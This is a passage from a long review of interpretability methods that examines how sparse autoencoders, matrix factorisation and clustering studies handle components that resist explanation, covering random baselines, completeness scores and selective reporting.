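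A simple way to get more stable latents is to pool latents from several runs and keep the ones that recur most. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries this way that, after brief further training, explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. The further training made some of the latents less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

### Adding an adjective

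A latent can also be unreliable within a single dictionary. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the latents active on a noun in sentences like "This is a shovel" with those active on the same noun after adding up to five adjectives. Typically, 20 to 60 percent of the original latents switched off, and more did so with more adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents stood for separate properties, the adjectives should have activated new latents without switching off the original ones.

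If such latents were mostly noise, they should be much harder to explain than the ones that stay on. Their automatic interpretability scores were only slightly lower, which Bolik and colleagues call weak evidence that current explanations capture them less well. Their behaviour doesn't look random either. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60 percent of the latents that disappeared had been detectable at an earlier layer. Of these, around 80 percent were close to zero on the noun before the SAE applied its cut-off, and few were strongly negative. The model had stopped representing whatever they respond to, or represented it more weakly, but it wasn't actively suppressing it.

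Some latents *should* switch off in this test. One that responds to a noun straight after "a" should not fire in "a yellow shovel". In TopK SAEs, some switching off is also built in, because the number of active latents is fixed and any new one has to displace another. But Bolik and colleagues found similar patterns in SAEs without a fixed number and in a type designed to reduce absorption, so neither displacement nor absorption seems to explain most of the losses. A latent labelled "tools" that switches on or off depending on the adjective may be responding to something narrower than tools. In that case it has a meaning that its label doesn't capture (a label gap).

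### Scores that random dictionaries also earn

How strongly an interpretability score suggests that a component is real depends on what a component that isn't real would score.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes tests on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with part of each SAE kept at or near random values. One version freezes the decoder, so every latent's direction is random. Another freezes the encoder, so what triggers each latent is random apart from a learned threshold. A third, "soft-frozen", lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

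The main finding, that these baselines nearly match ordinary SAEs, rests mostly on the soft-frozen version. With 160 active latents, the soft-frozen JumpReLU SAE explained 79 percent of the variance, against 85 percent for the ordinary one. For BatchTopK, the mean interpretability scores were 0.88 and 0.90 respectively. But a soft-frozen latent isn't very random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with something it has learned. That is a strong resemblance, since two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

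The fully frozen versions are a fairer test of randomness, and they did worse, explaining 58 and 60 percent of the variance. On a test of whether editing latents can change one fact about a city without disturbing others, BatchTopK SAEs with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, and ordinary ones about 0.72 to 0.74. But on a test of how well the best single latent identifies a concept, such as a profession or a language, the SAE with a frozen decoder matched the ordinary one at 0.70 in one setting. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, one will often match a concept by chance.

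Another control randomises the network instead of the SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Thomas Heap and others that SAEs trained on randomly initialised language models can still get plausible automatic explanations. When Gerasimov and colleagues ran their own version on an untrained GPT-2, latents again achieved high detection scores. An untrained network's activations still carry information about the input tokens, so a latent can learn to fire on "Monday" even though the network has learned nothing about Mondays. Stability did differ between the trained and untrained networks, since few latents from the untrained one reappeared in other runs.

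A high score means that the label predicts where the latent fires, so the "Monday" latent in the untrained network is labelled correctly. The score doesn't show that the network computes anything with the latent, or that another dictionary would contain it. As an invented example, suppose that 90 percent of latents from a normal dictionary and 60 percent from a random one pass some test. If a latent is equally likely to have come from either dictionary, a pass raises the probability that it came from the normal one only from 50 to 60 percent.

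A low score is also poor evidence of noise, since the latent that adjusts the model's confidence scores low but does real computation. So the number of unexplained components isn't the number of artefacts. It will leave out artefacts that have good labels and include components that do real computation but have no label.

### Known features that dictionaries miss

In artificial data, the real features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, when some features were much more common than others, TopK SAEs recovered 43 percent of them, and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 percent. Each dictionary had as many latents as there were features, so most latents in the weaker three can't have matched any feature closely. On the hypotheses above, those latents would be artefacts or mixtures. However, TopK recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common.

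Sarkar and Deka (2026) report a more extreme result in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*. They made 500 artificial features in 64 dimensions, with 50 of the features affecting the output, and trained basic SAEs of eight sizes. The SAEs recovered none of the 50 causal directions, even when a cosine similarity of 0.3 counted as a match.

That score of zero is unlikely to reflect a real limit of SAEs. In 64 dimensions, about one random direction in 130 has a cosine of at least 0.3 with any given direction, so a few hundred random latents should match most of the 50 by chance. Scoring below chance suggests a fault in the test, or a rule that counted only a few of the latents. The study also reports failing several criteria that its authors set in advance. The TopK result is better evidence on whether SAEs can recover known features.

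### Was the dictionary the problem?

The 2026 work on neurons calls into question the assumption, made so far, that a learned dictionary is the right way to decompose a network. An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions plus any bias, so a decomposition into neurons leaves no residual unless researchers discard some neurons. If most neurons are also interpretable, part of the remainder exists only because researchers used a dictionary instead of neurons.

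In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons that controls whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a singular or a plural verb, and found that about 200 were enough. The model's preference for the correct verb barely changed when they set all the other neurons to their average values, but almost disappeared when they did the same to the 200. About as many SAE latents were needed for the same effect.

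Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because those comparisons used the block's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs. However, the task is simple, with only four sentence templates, and even a small set of neurons may be hard to interpret.

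The most useful evidence on readability concerns why neurons look incoherent. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and the automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John, but the output is the same in both cases. Cammarata gives a similar example of a *Titanic* neuron with apparently unrelated functions. It often detected that "boat" was the next word, which the labelling tool missed because it used only earlier text. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", later in training detected "diy", and eventually also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

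These look like cases of unrecognised computation. Cammarata recalls that OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure, compared with roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in the recent audits. The models and standards differ, so better tools don't account for the whole difference. Still, if the unexplained share can fall that far without replacing neurons with new components, it was a poor guide to how much was noise.

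There are several reasons not to abandon dictionaries yet. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their descriptions predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron fires in a passage, but the comparison is with random text, which makes the task easy. In their tests, neurons had most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3 percent of their range, which still leaves a gap in the labels for weaker activations.

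Neurons also cover only part of the network. Most of the SAEs discussed here decompose the residual stream, which also contains the output of the attention layers. Even if every neuron were readable, an unexplained latent in the residual stream could still reflect real structure that an attention layer added.

inneratom-ai raise two further objections. The first concerns models that divide their neurons into groups, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. A neuron in one expert sees a sorted selection of tokens, which can make it look more selective than it is. In two such models, sorting the same tokens by k-means clustering made neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did. inneratom-ai haven't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

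The second objection is the number of neurons. To keep the loss within 2.9 percent of normal, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on every token. SAEs on a hundred layers, with 150 active latents each, would use 15,000 latents, though replacing all those layers would damage the predictions far more. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. To test the 90 percent estimate, inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study.

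## How do matrix factorisation and clustering studies treat what does not fit?

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for anyone to read. Matrix factorisation and clustering usually produce between five and a few hundred components, so a researcher could look at each one and list those with no clear meaning. The main studies on neural networks mostly handle the remainder in other ways, and some discard it before anyone sees it.

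### A hundred components for one layer

To factorise language-model neurons, Shafran and colleagues first picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia and had the language model GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. They then ran the 200 sentences through the models they were studying. Because these sentences were written to illustrate known concepts, they probably contain less that is hard to name than ordinary text does.

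Shafran and colleagues chose the number of components, *k*, by hand. They compared values of 100, 200, 300 and 400 by how well the components matched their labels. The match mostly improved as *k* grew, but at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B it got worse. They suggest that *k* may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts in that layer. This comparison favours readable components and does not measure how much activity they leave out.

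GPT-4o-mini also wrote the labels, based on the tokens on which each component is most active. It had to give the most obvious connection between the tokens in one sentence. The prompt included no option to answer that there was none, so a component that responds to unrelated tokens will probably get a label anyway.

A bad label should be exposed by the next step. GPT-4o-mini writes five sentences that fit the label and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers take the highest cosine similarity between the component and the activation on any token, and then compute

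*score = log(average for fitting sentences ÷ average for neutral sentences)*

In most layers and models, more than 75 percent of the components scored above zero. A minority scored below zero, meaning they responded more to the neutral sentences. Shafran and colleagues suggest noise or layer-specific biases as possible reasons. They include the negative scores in the published distributions, which is better than dropping them, but the scores don't show whether a component has no pattern or has the wrong label.

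A score above zero is also easy to reach. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 2.99 at layer 0 and 0.48 at layer 31. If the logarithms are natural, a typical component was about 20 times as similar to sentences that fit its label as to neutral ones at layer 0, but only 1.6 times as similar at layer 31. Most components score above zero at both layers, even though the labels describe them much less well at layer 31.

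Neither this test nor the study's other main test, which uses components to steer the model's output, measures the residual, but we can infer something about it from the method. For the Llama and Gemma models, the algorithm keeps only the largest 1 percent of the entries in each component. A hundred components could therefore cover every neuron in the layer only if no two of them shared a neuron. But one of the study's main findings is that components do share neurons. In GPT-2, for example, the components for the days of the week have a common core. Any overlap among the 100 components leaves some neurons outside all of them, and the activity of those neurons goes entirely into the residual. This amount may be small if the omitted neurons mostly have little activity.

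### Discarding the outliers

Researchers working on image classifiers faced the same choices several years earlier. ACE, a method that Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, looks for the visual concepts that a classifier associates with one class, such as police vans. It works as follows:

1. Take 50 images of the class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
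2. Resize each segment, run it through the classifier and record the activation at a late layer.
3. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means.
4. In each cluster, keep the 40 segments nearest the centre and discard the rest.
5. Discard clusters that are too small or come from too few images.
6. Score the importance of each remaining cluster to the class.

With these settings there are about 7,250 segments, and at most 1,000 of them survive step 4. ACE therefore discards at least 86 percent of the segments before anyone tries to interpret them. (It doesn't discard 86 percent of each picture, because the small segments overlap with the large ones.)

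Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a segment far from the others in its cluster is either meaningless or belongs to a concept too rare to form a cluster. Their example is a patch of grass that appears in only one picture of a police van. Removing such segments is reasonable if the aim is to describe what police vans have in common. It would be a bad way to look for rare things that a classifier responds to, because those are among the first things removed.

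The surviving clusters were very coherent. Thirty people picked the odd image out of six with 99 percent accuracy when the other five came from an ACE concept, and with 97 percent accuracy for hand-labelled concepts. When asked to describe a concept in one word, 56 percent on average chose the most common word or a synonym. These figures do not cover the discarded segments.

Some incoherent clusters got through, but none was among the five most important for any of the 100 classes tested. Ghorbani and colleagues say that the method may be at fault for the incoherence, or that things similar to the network may not look similar to people. These clusters may matter more to the classifier than their scores indicate, because the importance score depends on finding a direction in activation space that separates a cluster's segments from random ones. An incoherent cluster may not have a well-defined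 direction, and could then score poorly even if the classifier relied on some of its contents.

To test the importance scores, the researchers cut up new images and assigned every segment to the nearest concept, however poor the match. Segments like those discarded in step 4 would therefore count as examples of a named concept.

### Keeping the residual in the equation

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) object that ACE gives no way to tell how much information it loses, either in the segments it doesn't use or in the distances between the segments it uses and their cluster centres. Their alternative, ICE, replaces k-means with non-negative factorisation.

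ICE works on the last set of activations that still has a position in the image. After that point, the classifier only averages over positions and takes a weighted sum, so the effect of the residual on the score for a class can be written out exactly. Let *V* be the activations, *S* the amount of each component, *P* the components, *U* the residual, *w* the weights for the class and *b* a constant. Then

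*V = SP + U*

*class score = average(S)Pw + average(U)w + b*

The residual changes the score by *average(U)w*, so a small residual can have a large effect if it lies along *w*, while a large one can have none if it is at right angles to *w*.

Zhang and colleagues compared non-negative factorisation with k-means clustering and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance and allows negative amounts. Predictions from PCA's reconstructions were closest to the original classifier's, followed closely by those from non-negative factorisation, and those from k-means were furthest away.

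They also tested whether people could recognise the components. Participants saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five sets of example images showed the same concept, so random guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time.

| Classifier and images | Non-negative factorisation | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
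| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

PCA preserved the predictions best, but its results were the hardest for people to recognise. The advantage of non-negative factorisation over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3.

People were bad at noticing when they didn't understand a component. In the first row, the PCA group reported an average confidence of 78.3 percent and the non-negative factorisation group 77.7 percent, although the PCA group was right only about half as often. On the bird images, the PCA group was less confident. A study that asks people only whether a component makes sense to them could easily undercount the unexplained ones. The accuracy figures are probably inflated, because the test used only the five most heavily weighted of the ten components, on images that activated them strongly, and Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who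 scored below 20 percent.

Where accurate explanations are important, they suggest dealing with the residual by discarding the classifier's last layers and using the approximation in their place. With 30 or more components, this lowers accuracy by 2 to 5 percent for PCA and non-negative factorisation. The explanation then matches the new classifier perfectly, but this is no longer the original classifier. The language model that Engels fine-tuned to run on an SAE's reconstructions likewise differs from the original model.

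CRAFT, a later method, also uses non-negative factorisation. If a component seems to mix several concepts, CRAFT can break it down further at an earlier layer. It ranks components by Sobol indices, as *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) describes. A Sobol index measures how much of the variation in an output comes from varying one input.

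*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) points out that importance scores computed from a reconstruction describe the classifier running on that reconstruction, where its predictions may differ from those on the original. The components' contributions can add up exactly to the reconstructed score and still leave out everything the residual contributed.

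### Completeness scores

A completeness score measures whether a set of components is enough to reproduce a classifier's decisions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed the first version here in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*:

*completeness = (accuracy using only the components − chance accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of the classifier − chance accuracy)*

To get the first accuracy, they train a small network to reconstruct an activation from the amounts of the components, then feed that activation to the rest of the classifier. The formula resembles the one for loss recovered, but uses accuracy instead of loss and guessing as the baseline.

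They applied it to a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative with 90 percent accuracy. Four components had a completeness of 0.97. Since chance accuracy is 50 percent, this means that predictions based on the components alone were correct about 89 percent of the time.

Two of the four components respond to complaints, and another responds to praise such as "excellent" and "hilarious". The remaining one is vaguer. The most frequent words in its matching passages include "movies", "like" and "see", and Yeh and colleagues write that it seems to discuss the plot without directly praising or criticising the film. They credit it with 0.174 of the completeness, more than the component for praise. So a set of components can be nearly complete even though one of its larger contributors has a loose label. (The four contributions should add up to 0.97 by definition, but the published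 figures add up to only 0.90.)

A high completeness score is easier to get on a task like this than it sounds. The classifier has only two possible answers, so a single number that tracks how favourable a review is might be enough to get most reviews right. The score also counts correct answers rather than agreement with the classifier, so the components could get 89 percent of reviews right while disagreeing with the classifier about many of them.

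Completeness also differs from the share of relevant features that a method has found. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that checks whether an odd number of *m* features are present, where each feature is present half the time. Someone who knows all but one of the features can do no better than guess the model's output, so their completeness is 0, even if they have found 99 features out of 100.

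Yeh and colleagues also suggest that if completeness is very high but the components make no sense to people, the network may be basing its decisions on concepts that are hard to explain. On this view, an unreadable component can be a finding about the network. ACE, by contrast, is designed to remove unreadable segments as contamination.

### A component for everything left over

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) go further than ICE in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, and treat whatever is left over as a component in its own right. In their method, a component is a subspace that can contain many directions. They group activations with a clustering method designed to find such subspaces, and then collect all the directions at right angles to every component into one leftover subspace. Any activation is then exactly the sum of its parts:

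*x = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ + x(leftover)*

At the classifier's last layer, the score for a class is also a sum, with one contribution from each part plus a constant. The completeness score comes from splitting the class's weights *w* in the same way:

*completeness = 1 − ‖w(leftover)‖² ÷ ‖w‖²*

Vielhaben and colleagues compared three classifiers on ImageNet's "beach wagon" class, using five components for each. Completeness was 0.89 for ResNet50 and 0.84 for Swin-T, but only 0.49 for a ResNet50 trained with a newer procedure. For that last model, slightly more than half of the squared length of the class weights was in the leftover subspace. The newer procedure raised ResNet50's accuracy on ten classes from 80 to 84 percent, but five components captured much less of the resulting classifier.

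The leftover subspace gets its own heat maps and example images, like any other component. For one photograph of a police van, with completeness set at 0.5, it mainly covered the background. It was also the only part that counted against the classification as a police van, so people could not have learned this from the named components. But the researchers excluded it when they tested the effect of deleting components from images.

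This completeness score uses only the classifier's weights, so a leftover direction with a large weight lowers it even if no image varies along that direction. The method also gives the leftover's contribution to the classifier's score for each image, and this measure doesn't have that problem.

Multi-dimensional components also make the explanation look more compact than it is. To reach a completeness of 0.5 on the newer ResNet50, the method needed an average of 4.8 components, whereas PCA needed about 147. But those 4.8 components had an average of 44 dimensions each, or roughly 210 in total. The label "windows" would describe little of how activations vary within a 44-dimensional component, so much of what used to be residual may now be variation that the labels miss (the label gap).

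The residual may be less harmful to image classifiers than its size suggests. Kůr and colleagues proved that, at the last layer, the root-mean-square error in the class score can't exceed the root-mean-square size of the residual multiplied by the length of the weight vector. They then compared the actual error with this limit on a ResNet-50, using PCA, non-negative factorisation, k-means, an SAE and a nonlinear autoencoder. The error was about a quarter of the limit, or about a tenth when they decomposed the activations before the classifier averaged them over positions. Most of the residual lay in directions that the weights hardly use, and errors at different positions partly cancelled. This is encouraging for classifiers, but a language model has many more layers in which to use whatever a decomposition leaves out. Kůr and colleagues also stressed that their results are about recovering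 outputs, and that the meaning of the components has to be evaluated separately.

### Points that belong to no cluster

Clustering can completely hide a remainder or show it explicitly, depending on the algorithm. Suppose seven one-dimensional activations have the values 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13 and 22. The first six form two obvious groups, and 22 fits neither.

K-means with two clusters has to assign 22 to one of them. The best solution is {1, 2, 3} and {11, 12, 13, 22}. The centre of the second cluster is 14.5, which is higher than three of its four members and well below the fourth. Someone who looked only at the members nearest the centre would see 13 and 12, and might never learn that the cluster included 22.

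A density-based method needs a rule for what counts as crowded. Suppose a cluster must have at least three points, each within a distance of 1 from the next. The clusters are then {1, 2, 3} and {11, 12, 13}, and 22 remains unassigned. HDBSCAN applies a similar rule at many distances and keeps the clusters that persist, so the user doesn't have to pick one distance.

The unassigned point is now visible, but its effect on the FVU depends on an accounting choice that a paper could easily leave out:

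| Method and treatment of the odd point | Squared error | Total variation | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, two clusters | 79 | 347 | 23% |
| K-means, three clusters | 4 | 347 | 1% |
| Density-based, odd point dropped from both sums | 4 | 154 | 3% |
| Density-based, odd point replaced by the overall average | 169 | 347 | 49% |
| Density-based, odd point replaced by zero | 488 | 347 | 141% |

The last three rows describe the same clustering. Dropping the odd point gives a very low FVU because it removes the hardest case from the data. ACE similarly trims its k-means clusters, although it doesn't compute an FVU.

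K-means with three clusters has the lowest FVU because 22 becomes a cluster by itself. The residual has become a component with only one member, which is little evidence for choosing a label. ACE would discard this cluster in step 5.

The number of unassigned points also depends on the settings. Increasing the distance in the density rule from 1 to 9 would bring 22 into a cluster, since it is 9 away from 13. But it would also merge all seven points into one cluster, since the gap between the two obvious groups is only 8. A share of unassigned points means little unless the study also gives the settings. An unassigned point isn't necessarily noise either, since 22 could be a rare concept that occurred only once in the sample. Ghorbani and colleagues tried DBSCAN, an older density-based method, but got the most coherent clusters from k-means with trimming. That result doesn't show which method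 gives a more faithful account of what didn't fit.

### Conventions in other sciences

Other fields have used the same mathematics for longer, and several have standard ways to record components that they can't explain.

Cancer researchers apply non-negative matrix factorisation to counts of the different types of mutation in tumours. Each component is a mutational signature, a characteristic mix of mutations that some process leaves in DNA. The COSMIC catalogue gives every signature an identifier and a published profile, and proposes causes for some, such as tobacco smoking or ultraviolet light. It lists the cause of many others as "unknown", but their identifiers let later studies look for the same signatures in other tumours. The catalogue also includes signatures that are probably sequencing artefacts, so researchers can recognise them in new data.

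Neuroscientists use independent component analysis to separate brain recordings into sources that are as statistically independent as possible. If an EEG recording is split into as many components as there are electrodes, the reconstruction is exact, so the only remainder is the components that are hard to identify. ICLabel, a widely used classifier for EEG components, has classes for brain, muscle, eye and heart activity, two classes for electrical noise, and one called "other". People who sort the components of brain scans by hand often use an "unknown" class too. When cleaning the data, they commonly remove only the components they are confident are noise and keep the unknown ones, to avoid deleting real brain activity. Because these are judgement calls, researchers often have several raters label the same components and report how far the raters agree.

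Topic models decompose a collection of documents into topics, each a weighted list of words. The odd-one-out test that Ghorbani and colleagues used follows a 2009 paper on topic models, *Reading Tea Leaves*, by Jonathan Chang and others. Chang and colleagues found that models that predicted unseen text better could have less meaningful topics, much like PCA's components in the image study. David Mimno and colleagues later had subject experts rate topics as good, intermediate or bad, and record what was wrong with the poor ones. For example, a topic might join two unrelated sets of words, or its words might have no sensible connection.

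Many of these conventions would work for neural networks with little change. Researchers could give every component an entry, allow "unknown" as a label, list suspected artefacts separately and report agreement between raters. A labelling prompt like the one Shafran and colleagues used would need only one more sentence to allow the answer "no clear pattern". Kim and colleagues' system for SAE latents already has categories for different faults, but none for "unknown".

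The evidence behind the labels is harder to obtain for language models. Cancer researchers can compare a signature in smokers and non-smokers, or expose cells to a chemical and see which mutations appear. Neuroscientists know roughly what a heartbeat or a blink looks like in a recording, and where on the head to expect it. The experts who rated topics knew the subject of the documents. Nobody has a comparable independent record of what a language model's features are, so a label such as "artefact" has less evidence behind it.

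Network researchers have some advantages over biologists. They can rerun a model on the same input with one component switched off, and they can also use the other tests for artefacts from the previous section. However, these tests don't show what a component means. A COSMIC-style entry for an unexplained component could give its profile, how often it returns after retraining and what changes when it is switched off, and list its meaning as "unknown".

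## Which components are reported and which are left out?

A dictionary with thousands of latents is too large to print in full, and few papers list their unexplained components the way the cancer catalogue lists signatures of unknown cause. Researchers remove some components after training, screen out others before testing, set a minimum score for the rest, and then choose a few to show. Each step can be sensible, but together they determine what a phrase like "70 percent of components are interpretable" means.

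### Screens on activity

Dead latents, which never activate, are usually the first to be left out, and this can remove most of a dictionary. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that up to 90 percent of latents are dead in some cases. Leaving them out of an interpretability percentage is reasonable because they contribute nothing to any reconstruction, but it can make the result look much better. If a hypothetical dictionary has 10,000 latents, of which 4,000 activate and 2,000 have good explanations, the explained share is 50 percent of the live latents but only 20 percent of the dictionary.

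A bigger problem is that a latent for something rare looks dead if the text sample is too small. Readers can allow for this if a paper gives the number of latents trained, the number that fired, and the amount and kind of text checked.

Many studies also require a latent to fire some minimum number of times, because labeling a latent requires examples of it firing. This biases the results towards common features. Tian and colleagues' filters, for instance, removed about four-fifths of the sampled latents, and Enkhbayar's knockoff test covered only the most active 1.6 percent of the dictionary. If a paper reports how many latents failed each rule, readers can tell what share of the latents its percentages cover.

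At the other extreme, researchers sometimes discard dense latents. This probably raises the average interpretability score, but it can also remove useful information. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes an SAE training method that produces denser latents. These latents reduced absorption and made classifiers built on them more accurate, although the paper found no evidence that they were easier to interpret. Reporting only the number of discarded latents isn't enough, because a few very frequent ones can account for a lot of the reconstruction. It would help to also report how much the FVU rises without them.

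### From 150 latents to 17

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Piotr Jedryszek and Oliver Crook disclose unusually many of these choices. They examined an SAE with 2,048 latents, trained on the middle layer of the main trunk of Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each position in the chain, called a residue, is roughly analogous to a token in text.

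They sampled 150 latents that fire fairly rarely, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency. They screened out latents that were active almost everywhere or fired in fewer than ten proteins. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then took the intruder test on each remaining latent, with stretches of protein instead of passages of text. Guessing would again be right 20 percent of the time.

| Stage | Latents left | Share of those tested |
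|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 150 | |
| Passed the activity screen | 141 | 100% |
| Claude did better than guessing (*p* < 0.05) | 61 | 43% |
| Claude was right at least half the time | 17 | 12% |
| The context named in the label also held up | 11 | 8% |

The paper's results use the count of 17. The released code also stores the results of the weaker test, under the name "interpretable", so someone who counted from its output would get 61.

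The weaker test is quite easy to pass. A typical latent had 42 trials, and 14 correct answers are enough for significance at the 5 percent level, so a latent can pass even if Claude is wrong two times out of three. The test detects whether Claude can pick up *some* pattern. The stricter test is closer to what people usually mean by an interpretable latent, but its cut-off of one half is still a convention. If a study publishes the score of every latent it tested, readers can apply their own cut-off.

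For the last row of the table, Jedryszek and Crook checked the labels against databases of protein annotations and predicted structures. Every label named the right kind of amino acid. Most also named a context, such as "near a binding site", which was correct in 11 of the 16 cases they could test. They report the five failures alongside the successes and note that two of the failures are based on very few residues.

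They also disclose how they came to sample from that band. They mainly wanted to know whether stable latents, those that return when the SAE is retrained, are more likely to be interpretable. They first compared stable and unstable latents matched by firing frequency and found no difference in interpretability. They attribute this to the matching, which had drawn both groups from frequent latents, almost none of which were clearly interpretable. A broader sample showed a relationship, but partly because latents for single amino acids are both stable and easy to recognise. They focused on the lower band only after these comparisons, where a separate analysis had suggested the effect was concentrated.

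In that band, nine of the 17 stable latents passed the stricter test, compared with eight of the 124 others. Given the earlier design, we should not expect the advantage of stable latents or the overall 12 percent pass rate to hold for frequent latents, though a reader who saw only this result might expect it to hold throughout the dictionary. Judging all 141 latents cost $28.76, so a random sample of the same size from the whole dictionary would have been affordable, although it would have answered a different question.

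### What a failed test can mean

The Boltz-1 study is also a good source of reasons not to equate a failed test with a meaningless component.

Claude's judgments depended mostly on which amino acid was highlighted. A simple rule based only on this, with no language model, was right slightly more often than Claude (36.3 percent of trials against 34.3), and 16 of the 17 latents that passed with Claude also passed with the rule. In 150 trials, the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the other examples, and Claude was right in only 15 percent of these. A latent that responds to a structure made of varied amino acids would therefore tend to fail. Nobody knows how many of the 124 rejected latents are like this.

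An earlier version of the test was broken because it allowed Claude only 16 tokens for its answer. Claude scored 17 percent on 20 latents already known to respond to single amino acids, and 97 percent on the same latents when allowed 512 tokens. Jedryszek and Crook say they added this check on known latents only because pilot scores looked suspiciously flat. Without it, they could easily have reported that the dictionary contained almost nothing interpretable. Any study that rejects components by score should also report the scores of some components whose meaning is already known.

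Filtering by stability introduces another bias. Five of the 17 successful latents marked functional sites in proteins, such as zinc-binding sites, and a rule that kept only stable latents would have discarded four of them. One of these fires on a particular histidine (an amino acid) in the active site of kinases, a family of enzymes. It fired on nine of the 23 examples in the data, 114 times the rate for histidines in general. The subspaces around these latents matched poorly between runs, so the latents did not seem to be different mixtures of the same underlying directions.

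This suggests that a latent that does not reappear after retraining is not necessarily an artefact. But Jedryszek and Crook showed only that a handful of latents coincide with known biology. They did not test whether Boltz-1 uses them.

### Strong activations and chosen examples

Studies show readers some of the components they find, usually through the inputs that activate them most. *Curve Detectors*, a study of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, acknowledges that showing that strong firing reliably indicates a curve is fairly easy. Other claims are more contentious, including whether the neurons respond to curves themselves or to something that tends to occur with them. Showing only the strongest activations hides weak firing on unrelated inputs, which makes the label gap look smaller than it is.

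A remedy was available by 2017, when *Feature Visualization* pointed out that dataset examples can cover the whole range of activation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, does this by dividing the range from zero to the maximum into ten equal intervals and sampling images from each. But equal intervals don't contain equal numbers of activations. If, for example, 90 percent of a latent's activations were in the lowest interval, they would get only a tenth of the display. Printing the number of activations beside each interval would correct for this.

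Gorton's paper reports components by example, showing one SAE latent from each of five layers and new curve detectors that respond to orientations no single neuron covered. Gorton calls it a very early report and says that the examples seem representative, without trying to demonstrate this. Accordingly, Gorton claims only that "there exist" interpretable latents that were not visible as neurons, and that "some" polysemantic neurons split into simpler parts. The examples can't be used to estimate what share of latents is interpretable, and Gorton doesn't use them that way.

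The examples also come from an SAE trained on a selected sample of activations. Most positions in an image, such as plain background, produce small activations, so Gorton saved computation by sampling positions in proportion to the size of their activation. The paper discloses this sampling, which matters for the remainder because a dictionary trained this way may reconstruct weak activations less well than its best latents suggest.

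### Is one good example enough?

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that the field relies too much on examples of this kind. A striking picture makes people feel that they understand the network, whether or not the picture is faithful to it. Researchers who choose pictures by eye can unintentionally select the ones that fit their expectations. Readers then assume that the picture represents the neuron and that the neuron represents the network, although often nobody has tested either assumption.

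Ferenc Huszár gives the example of a neuron that responds to random static. A method that generates the neuron's ideal input might produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron in practice.

Leavitt and Morcos also question whether readable neurons are the important ones. They cite a 2018 study by Morcos and others in which neurons that responded selectively to one class of image were no more important to the network than neurons that were hard to interpret, and perhaps less. Later results were mixed. In one language study, switching off neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than switching off less selective ones. But if the most readable components are not always the most important, a paper that shows its most readable components may be leaving out some of the most important.

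They mainly recommend replacing existence claims with predictions that could fail. "We should find neurons that respond to curves" is a weak hypothesis, because we learn little about how the network works from finding a few such neurons. A stronger one is that switching off curve neurons will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. Researchers who show examples should also show where these lie in the overall distribution.

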